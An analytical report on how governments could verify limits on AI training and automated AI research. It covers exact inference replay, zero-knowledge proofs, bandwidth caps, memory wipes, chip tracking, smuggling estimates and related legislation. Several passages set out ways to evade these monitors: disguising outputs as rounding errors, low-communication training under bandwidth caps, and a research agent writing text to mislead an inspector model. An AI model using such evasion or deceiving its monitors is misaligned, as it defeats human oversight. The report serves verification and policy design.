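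A mismatch does not prove cheating, because a software bug or a flipped bit in memory could also cause one. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its replay, 3,000 replays a month would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya warns that an operator who can blame malfunctions has less to fear from a mismatch, and that a verifier who treats every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to test the system together and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

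The formula also covers only work that appears in the records. An experiment could run inside a pod and send its result out as a few numbers hidden in one approved reply, which the verifier would be unlikely to sample. Compute accounting could catch this by using the replays to measure how much computing the declared work required. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that declared work should account for more than 95% of the computing, because a country might have 5% of its chips in secret data centers anyway and would gain little by hiding less than that in monitored ones. This standard is hard to meet because chips in normal use are often far from fully occupied.

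### Why the replay has to be exact

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An AI chip performs huge numbers of additions in parallel, in an order that depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in a sum can lead the model to choose a different token, which may change the rest of the reply.

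A verifier who tolerates small rounding differences gives the operator room to hide data. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, current prototypes would let an operator disguise about 1% of outputs. A developer could run an undeclared model on monitored chips, generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and send out the best 1% disguised as rounding errors. Hidden chips elsewhere would then train on them. The developer would lose little, because most attempts teach the model almost nothing. By the essay's estimate, the share that can be disguised has to fall below 0.01% to hinder this kind of training.

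A separate paper by Cankaya, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), argues that operators can make replay exact with almost no overhead. They need to record the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. Once operators have recorded all this, they can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

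Cankaya has written software that reproduces the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights, so the replay machine does not need the same type of chip. The software is slow, and nobody has shown the same for a leading model in commercial service. Agents are harder to replay because they use tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* warns that developers would have to redesign their models and agent software to remove other sources of unpredictability, such as steps that finish in a different order each time.

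### Who has to trust the replay machine

The verifier needs a replay machine that reports results accurately, and the operator needs one that does not leak the operator's secrets. Instead of relying on a single machine to satisfy both, Cankaya proposes a sealed facility with at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the facility only if their results matched. A compromised machine could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a mismatch, so the two sides would have to set a limit on such faults.

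Even a government that trusts its own engineers may be unable to build a fast AI chip that is secure against another state. Cankaya would therefore pair an ordinary AI chip with a small, simple device that controls it. The device gives the chip the recorded request, withholds the recorded reply, and compares the chip's reply with the recorded one. Someone who had tampered with the chip could not make it copy the recorded reply, because the chip never receives that reply.

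Replay on the operator's own machines would avoid the risk of leaks, but the verifier could not read the program, so the operator could declare a training program and replay it perfectly without the verifier recognizing it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes testing whether a workload is compartmentalized, which does not require reading the program. A workload is compartmentalized if it splits into separate pieces that all start from the same fixed program and weights, and each piece stays within set limits on its input, output and computation.

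Inference fits these limits easily. A request of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes at two bytes per token, and the reply is usually shorter. Training does not fit, because each step needs the weights and optimizer data from the previous step. For a trillion-weight model, these take up 8 terabytes even in a compact format of eight bytes per weight, which is 4 million times the size of the request. The operator cannot put the whole run into one piece either, because a trillion tokens of training text would be a million times the size of the request, and the computation would far exceed the limit.

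Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their test during a leading training run, even if it used algorithms designed to deceive the test. Limits this tight would also block most small experiments. Training a model with a billion weights requires passing about 8 gigabytes of data from step to step, 4,000 times the allowance in the example. But research agents would pass, because reading and writing code is ordinary inference. A company could keep its agents in the monitored pods and run their experiments on whatever chips the agreement exempts.

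### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed facility. It is a piece of data that convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. For a language model, the statement has the form

C(x, w) = y

where *C* is the model's architecture, *x* the request, *y* the reply and *w* the secret weights. The operator first publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights. It then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce the reply. The verifier can check the proof without seeing them.

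Creating such a proof takes far longer than running the model. Cankaya cites measurements from two systems. ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove a computation of only 189 million operations, which the example chip could perform in less than a millionth of a second. zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At 40% utilization, the pass itself would take about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

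This overhead would rule out proving everything, but the verifier needs proofs for only a sample. One A100 could produce 107 such proofs a day, so 28 could produce in a day the 3,000 that limit false records to 0.1%. In Cankaya's account of zkLLM, proving time grows with about the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large would take about ten times as long. A request of 100,000 tokens, which is plausible for a research agent, might multiply that time by another 50. At that rate, 3,000 proofs a month would keep about 450 A100s busy, less than 0.5% of a cluster of 100,000 chips. This extrapolates a long way from one small model, but it suggests that the computation needed for proofs may be less of an obstacle than the overhead figures imply.

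Rounding may be a more serious problem. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they only approximate the chip's arithmetic, and nobody has yet reproduced its rounding exactly inside a proof. Most systems also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. For research agents, a proof could establish which model wrote a reply, but not the reply's purpose, unless someone could express that purpose as a mathematical condition.

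### Limiting the speed of the links

A cap on the speed of the links between pods, like the one in RAND's fixed set, could hinder training without anyone reading or replaying the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, so they proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. The operator could easily falsify their monitor, which was a program on the operator's own servers, so a real system would need protected hardware.

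Suppose each pod may exchange 10 megabytes per second. Sending one update for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, takes

10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours

Standard training exchanges an update at every step. If a step normally takes 10 seconds, the limit slows the run about 10,000 times.

Low-communication training weakens this barrier. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then exchange only a summary of what changed. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, exchanging updates every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The bursts were still easy to recognize, but newer methods send the data in small portions spread over time.

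*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using this approach to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for a value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per weight. That is about 146 times less data than sending every value at 32 bits. With the same method, an update for a trillion-weight model would be 27 gigabytes.

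The remaining protection depends on the cap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a cap of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack of about 100 chips, based on Google's average text traffic. Lucid Computing recommends 125 megabytes per second for a 72-GPU rack, to leave room for the busiest mix of text and images. The table assumes that 30 steps take five minutes and the update is sent afterwards.

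| Limit per pod | Full update, one byte per weight | Update compressed as in Covenant-72B | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 4 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 90 times |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 3.2 days | 900 times |

These slowdowns include only the time to send an update. Participants in the Covenant project also downloaded one another's updates. With 100 pods under the same limit, downloading would take about 100 times as long as sending, unless a machine outside the pods combined the updates first.

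It is uncertain whether such strong compression works for the largest models. The Covenant run used about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far less than a leading model. Its results were close to those of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, but the two used different training data and methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues made a closer comparison at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Eight groups of chips exchanged about 100 times less data than usual and matched standard training on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights.

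Google mainly wanted to cope with broken chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to improve these methods, and a bandwidth limit that works today could become much less effective without anyone trying to evade it.

Lucid Computing's design adds two obstacles to training that do not depend on the size of the updates. First, each pod has only enough memory to run a current leading model. Training a model ten times as large, with 60 trillion weights, would require the memory of at least 36 pods, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Second, a router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard to get those results to the right pod. Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least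 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has tested the design.

As with a fixed set, small experiments avoid all these obstacles because they fit inside one pod. At the performance assumed in the earlier examples, 72 chips could complete an experiment of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 40 days. A model with 10 billion weights would train on about 1.7 trillion tokens of text, or 3.3 terabytes, in such an experiment. Even a link limited to 1 megabyte per second could deliver that within those 40 days.

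A limit designed for text would not slow research agents much or reveal what they do. But Lucid's plan would change how they work, because it moves their tools out of the pods. An agent could still write an experiment inside a pod but would have to run it outside. Lucid expects this to most disrupt research that relies on interactive debugging and custom code, which includes much of an AI laboratory's work.

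### Wiping the memory

A verifier can also require operators to regularly erase a pod's memory and reload only approved models. This would delete any undeclared model or partly finished training run. The proof of erasure resembles Monfared and colleagues' timed memory test, except that the verifier's data must fill the whole memory so that nothing else fits. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine.

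The data comes from a chain of hashes, each calculated from earlier ones, so the verifier only has to send a short starting value. Some hashes would be quick to recalculate, so an operator could avoid storing them. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering company that tests verification hardware, therefore uses only hashes that are hard to recalculate. In one configuration, this meant calculating about 2,000 times as many hashes as would fit in the memory. Splitting the memory into sections made the process much faster.

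Amodo Design estimates that fully wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without its disks. It extrapolated both figures. The 43 minutes come from tests on a server with H200 GPUs. The 24 hours come from a test on a single 1-terabyte drive, which took about 1 hour and 35 minutes to fill because its write speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. That time was multiplied by 15 because the GB200 has 15 terabytes of storage. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, and operators could also move the disks out of the pods.

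*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls for wipes every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. The essay's concern is reinforcement learning with a small undeclared model of about 3 gigabytes. Loading that model takes 8 hours at 100 kilobytes per second, so wipes every few hours would interfere with loading. At 10 megabytes per second, it takes five minutes. Less frequent wipes could still stop larger models. A link running at 10 megabytes per second can deliver 864 gigabytes in 24 hours, too little for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. A 43-minute wipe each day would take up about 3% of the pod's working time.

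Agents lose very little in a wipe. The operator reloads the approved model, and the agents reread their notes and code, which are tiny compared with the model. The test data reveals nothing about what they were doing.

### Reading what the agents wrote

Of these methods, only replay with screening gives the verifier's software access to the agents' text. Cankaya regards a forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect, and covert AI research by approved agents would be such a use. The replay would match, so the screening software would have to recognize from the request and reply that the agent was, for example, improving a training algorithm.

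Cankaya suggests giving this task to inspector agents, which are language models that read the sampled records inside the sealed facility. In one existing protocol, the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much confidential material can leak. However, a research agent could write text to mislead the inspector. The operator could also divide a project into requests that each look harmless, so the inspector might need the whole session to understand a single reply.

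The samples could also show what share of a company's inference is used for AI research, much as Shavit's snapshots could show how it divides its computing. With 3,000 random replies, the sampling error would be less than two percentage points, but mistakes by the inspector could matter more. If the inspector wrongly labeled 5% of the replies unrelated to research as research, a true share of 30% would appear as 33.5%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as AI research before anyone could measure how often the inspector is wrong.

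## Which chips the mechanisms can reach

Taps and power meters work on chips of any age or make, but only in buildings the verifier knows about. Mechanisms inside the chip could in principle work anywhere, but they need the manufacturer's help, and many of them can't be added to chips already sold.

### What each mechanism has to change

| Change needed | Examples | Chips it can reach | Estimated lead time |
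|---|---|---|---|
| New silicon | Petrie's security blocks, circuits that slow language models | Only chips made after the redesign | More than two years |
| New circuit board | A controller that hashes the weights sent to the chip | Mainly newly built boards | Months |
| New firmware or software | License checks, weight snapshots, location checks | New chips, and installed ones whose operators update them | One to two months |
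| Device attached on site | Power probes, network taps, bandwidth limits | Any chip in a declared building | Weeks to months |

The first three lead times are informal estimates based on conversations with semiconductor companies. The fourth is Cankaya's design goal.

A silicon change begun now could appear in Nvidia's Feynman generation at the earliest, which is planned for 2028. The first models trained on Blackwell chips came out about a year after the chips did, so the change might not affect leading models until 2029. Adding a small controller to a board is much quicker. Changing the board's memory could take longer, because memory is in short supply. Board and firmware changes can begin partway through a generation's production run, so even if they started late, they would still cover some of its chips.

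Petrie's estimate for firmware licensing is longer, at up to a year including deployment. The difference is plausible because licensing firmware, unlike an ordinary update, has to withstand an operator who wants to remove it.

All of these routes are easier while a handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, because a government needs only a few firms to cooperate. Ansari warns that the time left to use this advantage is shrinking, and that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty may take about that long to develop and spread.

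### How fast new chips replace old ones

A mechanism that works only in new chips covers a growing share of the world's computing power as companies buy more of them. Suppose installed computing power doubles every ten months, in line with recent growth, and nobody retires a chip. After *t* months, today's chips make up this share of the total:

share = 2<sup>−t/10</sup>

| Years from now | Total computing power (today = 1) | Share from today's chips | Training output of today's chips (today = 1) |
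|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 44% | 6 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 19% | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 8% | 256 |

The last column shows how many models of a fixed ability today's chips could train in a month, compared with now. It assumes that the chips perform no more operations than before and uses Chan and colleagues' estimate that the computation needed to train each model halves every 4.5 months. The column probably overstates the gain somewhat, because some new methods need number formats that older chips lack.

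The share of total computing power that today's chips will provide in two years depends heavily on how fast the total grows. They would provide 9% if it doubled every seven months and 30% if it doubled every 14 months.

The date when the first controlled chips ship matters more than today's stock. If every new chip had a control starting two years from now, the uncovered stock would by then be 5.3 times as large as today's, and two years later it would make up 19% of the total. If a board change added the control starting in six months, the uncovered stock would be only 1.5 times today's, or about 5% of the total four years from now. But manufacturers keep selling older models for a while after a new one appears, so the uncovered stock would be larger in both cases.

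Even a small uncovered share can be enough for research, because the operator decides which work runs where. Suppose a company with 100,000 uncovered chips grows as fast as the rest of the industry. In two years it has the equivalent of 528,000 chips, 81% of them covered. It could serve all its customers on the new chips and run its experiments on the old ones, which could complete 1,000 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 29 days. A regulator would see 81% coverage even though the company's research was unaffected.

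To prevent this, a government could require firmware updates for the old chips, attach devices to the buildings that house them, or make the company retire them. Firmware updates are the cheapest option, but someone who has bought smuggled chips has no reason to install one.

### Estimating unmonitored compute

Unmonitored compute includes smuggled chips, chips at undeclared sites, chips from manufacturers that don't take part, and consumer hardware. Researchers have studied smuggling in the most detail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 have the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate is 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the computing power in China.

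Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, which is close to the bottom of the range. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on location verification, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg. Investigators have exposed more than ten schemes, but the total depends heavily on whether these represent half of all smuggling or a tenth. The interview also cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That figure counts chips regardless of computing power, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

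Trade records can also reveal routes into China that no prosecutor has pursued, though they don't give a total. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three likely routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

At the performance assumed in the earlier examples, 660,000 H100s could complete 6,600 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites, which would seriously hinder one huge training run but only slightly hinder separate experiments. The Chinese government may know about these chips, in which case it could declare them under an agreement with the United States.

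The size of undeclared sites is much more speculative. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assumes that a country might keep 5% of its chips in secret data centers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so 5% would be 100,000, as many as the whole cluster in the earlier examples. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. It should work best on large ones, because a hundred H100s with their servers draw only roughly 130 kilowatts, which is not unusual for a commercial building.

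Nvidia's firmware can't control chips from other manufacturers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production combined, so Chinese-made chips account for at most that many. In the United States, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both. The problem is milder there because these chips are in large data centers with known owners, so a US regulator could reach them through separate rules for each manufacturer.

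Consumer graphics cards are the hardest to register because people buy them for games. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and about a sixth of an H100's speed in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. In about 23 days, a hundred of them could do as much computation as Anthropic's $18,000 project, provided each experiment fit on one card or a few. They would be poorly suited to running the research agents, because a leading model needs fast links between chips and far more memory.

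| Kind of unmonitored compute | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips in China, end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI's statistical model |
| Undeclared sites in China | 100,000 | Assumed 5% of the country's total |
| Chinese-made chips | At most 1.2 million | Implied by Epoch AI's comparison with legal supply |
| Each million high-end gaming cards | 170,000 | A sixth of an H100's speed per card |

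The categories overlap, since a smuggled chip may well be at an undeclared site, so adding up the rows would count some chips twice.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Smuggled chips would be easier to find if a chip could prove where it is. In the method that researchers favor, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far away the chip can be:

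greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore sends a chip a signal and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the 10 milliseconds cover the trip in both directions. Even at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers, which rules out China, since its nearest part is more than 1,800 kilometers from Singapore. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

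An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A chip at its declared location may fail the test if the network is congested, so landmarks have to be close to the data centers and repeat their measurements.

The signature prevents another computer near the landmark from answering for the chip. But if an attacker extracts the chip's private key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a report that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

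*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already found methods based on response delay the most promising. CSET's 2026 study compared them with alternatives. It assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and response-time checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

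The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks in any of them. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. It expects response-time checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

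CSET puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between neighboring data centers. Twenty miles adds only a third of a millisecond to the round-trip time, so small network delays can greatly affect the location estimate.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. The chips those companies buy could pass every location check. For limiting automated research, location checks are mainly useful for keeping a register of chips, which Shavit's inspections and most licensing schemes need.

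### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that checks the location of its chips. Before its release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional update that uses the chips' confidential computing features and response times. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free and open source. Customers can use it to locate their GPUs, monitor their condition, and cryptographically verify their integrity.

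On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-U.S. neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) to use the tool. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips in China is more than six times that number, although the estimate measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

The announcement gave no start date, list of covered chip models, or consequences for companies that refused. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which leaves out the H100 and H200. A smuggler could avoid the tool by not installing it. But if Nvidia knows that it sold 5,000 chips to a neocloud and only 4,000 report in, it has a reason to send someone to look.

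Fleet Intelligence could also be used to monitor workloads, since it already collects data on the chips' performance and condition. But a rule would have to require operators to share signed readings.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced the House version on May 15, 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the bill covered some high-end consumer GPUs as well as AI accelerators.

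The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose from several kinds, including response-time checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman also considers a year too long. At the growth rate in the fleet example, the stock of chips would more than double in that time.

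The committee's text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover chips that American laboratories use in the United States, or chips already abroad that stay with their current owners. It could help a government find smuggled chips, but it would not apply to most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use to automate their research.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association had earlier joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. It also describes the worry that foreign buyers would avoid chips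 the US government can track.

Representative Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had never put anything in writing, but had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs.

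Foster supports the bill, but Nvidia's own product is consistent with his account. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also supports the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100s too. It argues that the trade groups set an impossible condition by demanding validation at global scale before any deployment. The objection that basic location checks are infeasible now seems weak. It is much less certain how well they would withstand a capable smuggler, and the concern about foreign buyers doesn't depend on the technology.

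### The annual defense bill

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

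On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to it. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the details of the tracking requirement could still change.

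The other two bills deal with supply. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment used to make advanced chips. Both would only slow the growth of China's stock of advanced chips.

### Remote access

Chinese companies can get access to chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting this, and it took effect three days later. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centers outside the United States need a license if they supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. According to Martin, the rules also require licenses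 to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers at higher risk of diversion.

Under US export rules, a chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers has 16,000 points, so the limit equals 750 such chips. They could complete seven experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 29 days. If the limit applies to each data center separately, a company could rent just under 750 chips from each of several providers, and regulators would again face the problem of compute structuring.

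The rule depends on data centers knowing who their customers are, which they can't learn from any location check. Nvidia now collects some of this information itself, by requiring neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips.

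## Combining mechanisms to verify a limit on automated research

No single mechanism can verify a limit on automated research. A regulator would have to combine several and choose a rule that the combination can check.

### Checking a research budget

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests one such rule as an early step. In the summary of his proposals by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an AI company might have to use 80% of its computing to serve customers and could use 20% for R&D. A company with 100,000 chips could then complete up to 200 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 29 days, or fewer if its research agents used some of the 20,000 research chips. A regulator could check the rule in four steps:

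1. *Find the chips.* Sales records, location checks and inspections produce a register of the company's chips and their sites.
2. *Confirm the customer work.* Network taps record the traffic of the pods that serve customers, and the verifier replays a sample. Contracts and payments help show that the customers are real.
3. *Count the rest as research.* Meters give the total computation. The verifier subtracts the confirmed customer work and charges everything else to the research budget.
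4. *Look for what the instruments miss.* Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may reveal a hidden site or a customer that is secretly part of the company.

Because of the third step, the verifier never has to recognize research from power draw or traffic. But if the verifier credits the company with even 5% too much customer work, that frees 4,000 chips and enlarges the research budget by a fifth.

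### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification in a similar way. A verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as claimed and followed the rules. It also has to establish that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. They describe six layers that could each contribute to all of this:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
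| Security features in chips | Logs and signed records of the work | Untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with rerun work | Unsolved problems in estimating how much work a chip can do |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Loyal accomplices |
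| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The others are there because a determined state may find a way around it. If each layer had only a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

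1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 98.4%

This figure falls to 89% if there is a 10% chance that a shared weakness lets one trick defeat all six layers. Some layers do share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both miss undeclared buildings, and both may depend on the same trusted cluster to rerun work. More layers also bring more false alarms. If each of the six had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, an honest operator would face at least one in about 6% of months.

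The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but automated research may weaken them. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, it is 18%.

### Three plans for pacing AI research

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees called for international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." IFP says the request rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first and considers the other two plausible but hard to measure. The letter does not define pacing, and the available plans would limit quite different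 things.

Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the strictest of these plans in 2025. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. States would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the performance assumed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. The coalition would therefore monitor all of the thousand experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but the size limit alone would not prohibit them.

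The agreement also bans research that brings superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban could cover research agents, but a verifier would need evidence of what people and agents were working on, which chip records don't contain. The plan's proponents accept that it would give up useful AI and the US lead, and impose costs on industry. They also acknowledge that verification could leak secrets and that the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course opens more.

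*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue under joint supervision. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s to take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the text, estimates that they could trace 98.5% of chips. China now has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, so the untraced 1.5% would be 30,000, enough to run 300 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each in 29 days. The plan's forecasters think a covert project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

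Plan A would separate clusters that serve customers from clusters used for research. Those serving customers would run only inference, with bandwidth limits, memory wipes and replay to keep them from training models, and customers' conversations would stay private. Research clusters would have almost no privacy, because companies would have to publish how they train their models and what those clusters are doing. This division suits a limit on automated research fairly well, because agents would need a research cluster to test most of their ideas.

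Both governments would also set a ceiling on the capabilities of new models and raise it together. In the scenario, they pause for about ten years once AI systems match the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A.

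IFP proposes preparing for a limit without adopting one yet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would write guidelines with advice from companies and outside experts. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk from automated research, specify the human oversight such research requires, and explain how companies should move chips and staff to other work once they cross a threshold. Progress might still be much faster than today. Because the plan mainly uses incentives, it needs less evidence than a treaty, but the government would still have to know how companies divide their computing, and it would have to decide which research counts as dangerous.

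### Can chips verify a limit on capabilities?

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting what models can do instead of what goes into making them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text. Its usual form is the average loss,

loss = average of −ln *p*

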